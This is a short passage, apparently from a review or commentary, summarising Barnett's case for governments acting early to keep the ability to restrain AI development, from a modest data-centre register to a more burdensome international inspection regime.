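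Barnett's main worry is that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI without noticing, because nobody understands AI development well enough to say when that would happen. He therefore recommends acting early. A register of large data centres would be a fairly small burden, and it would be useful even to a government that never wanted to restrict AI. His full system, with inspectors from rival states and limits on research, would be far more burdensome, and the case for it depends heavily on the kind of probability that people judge badly both before and after the event.
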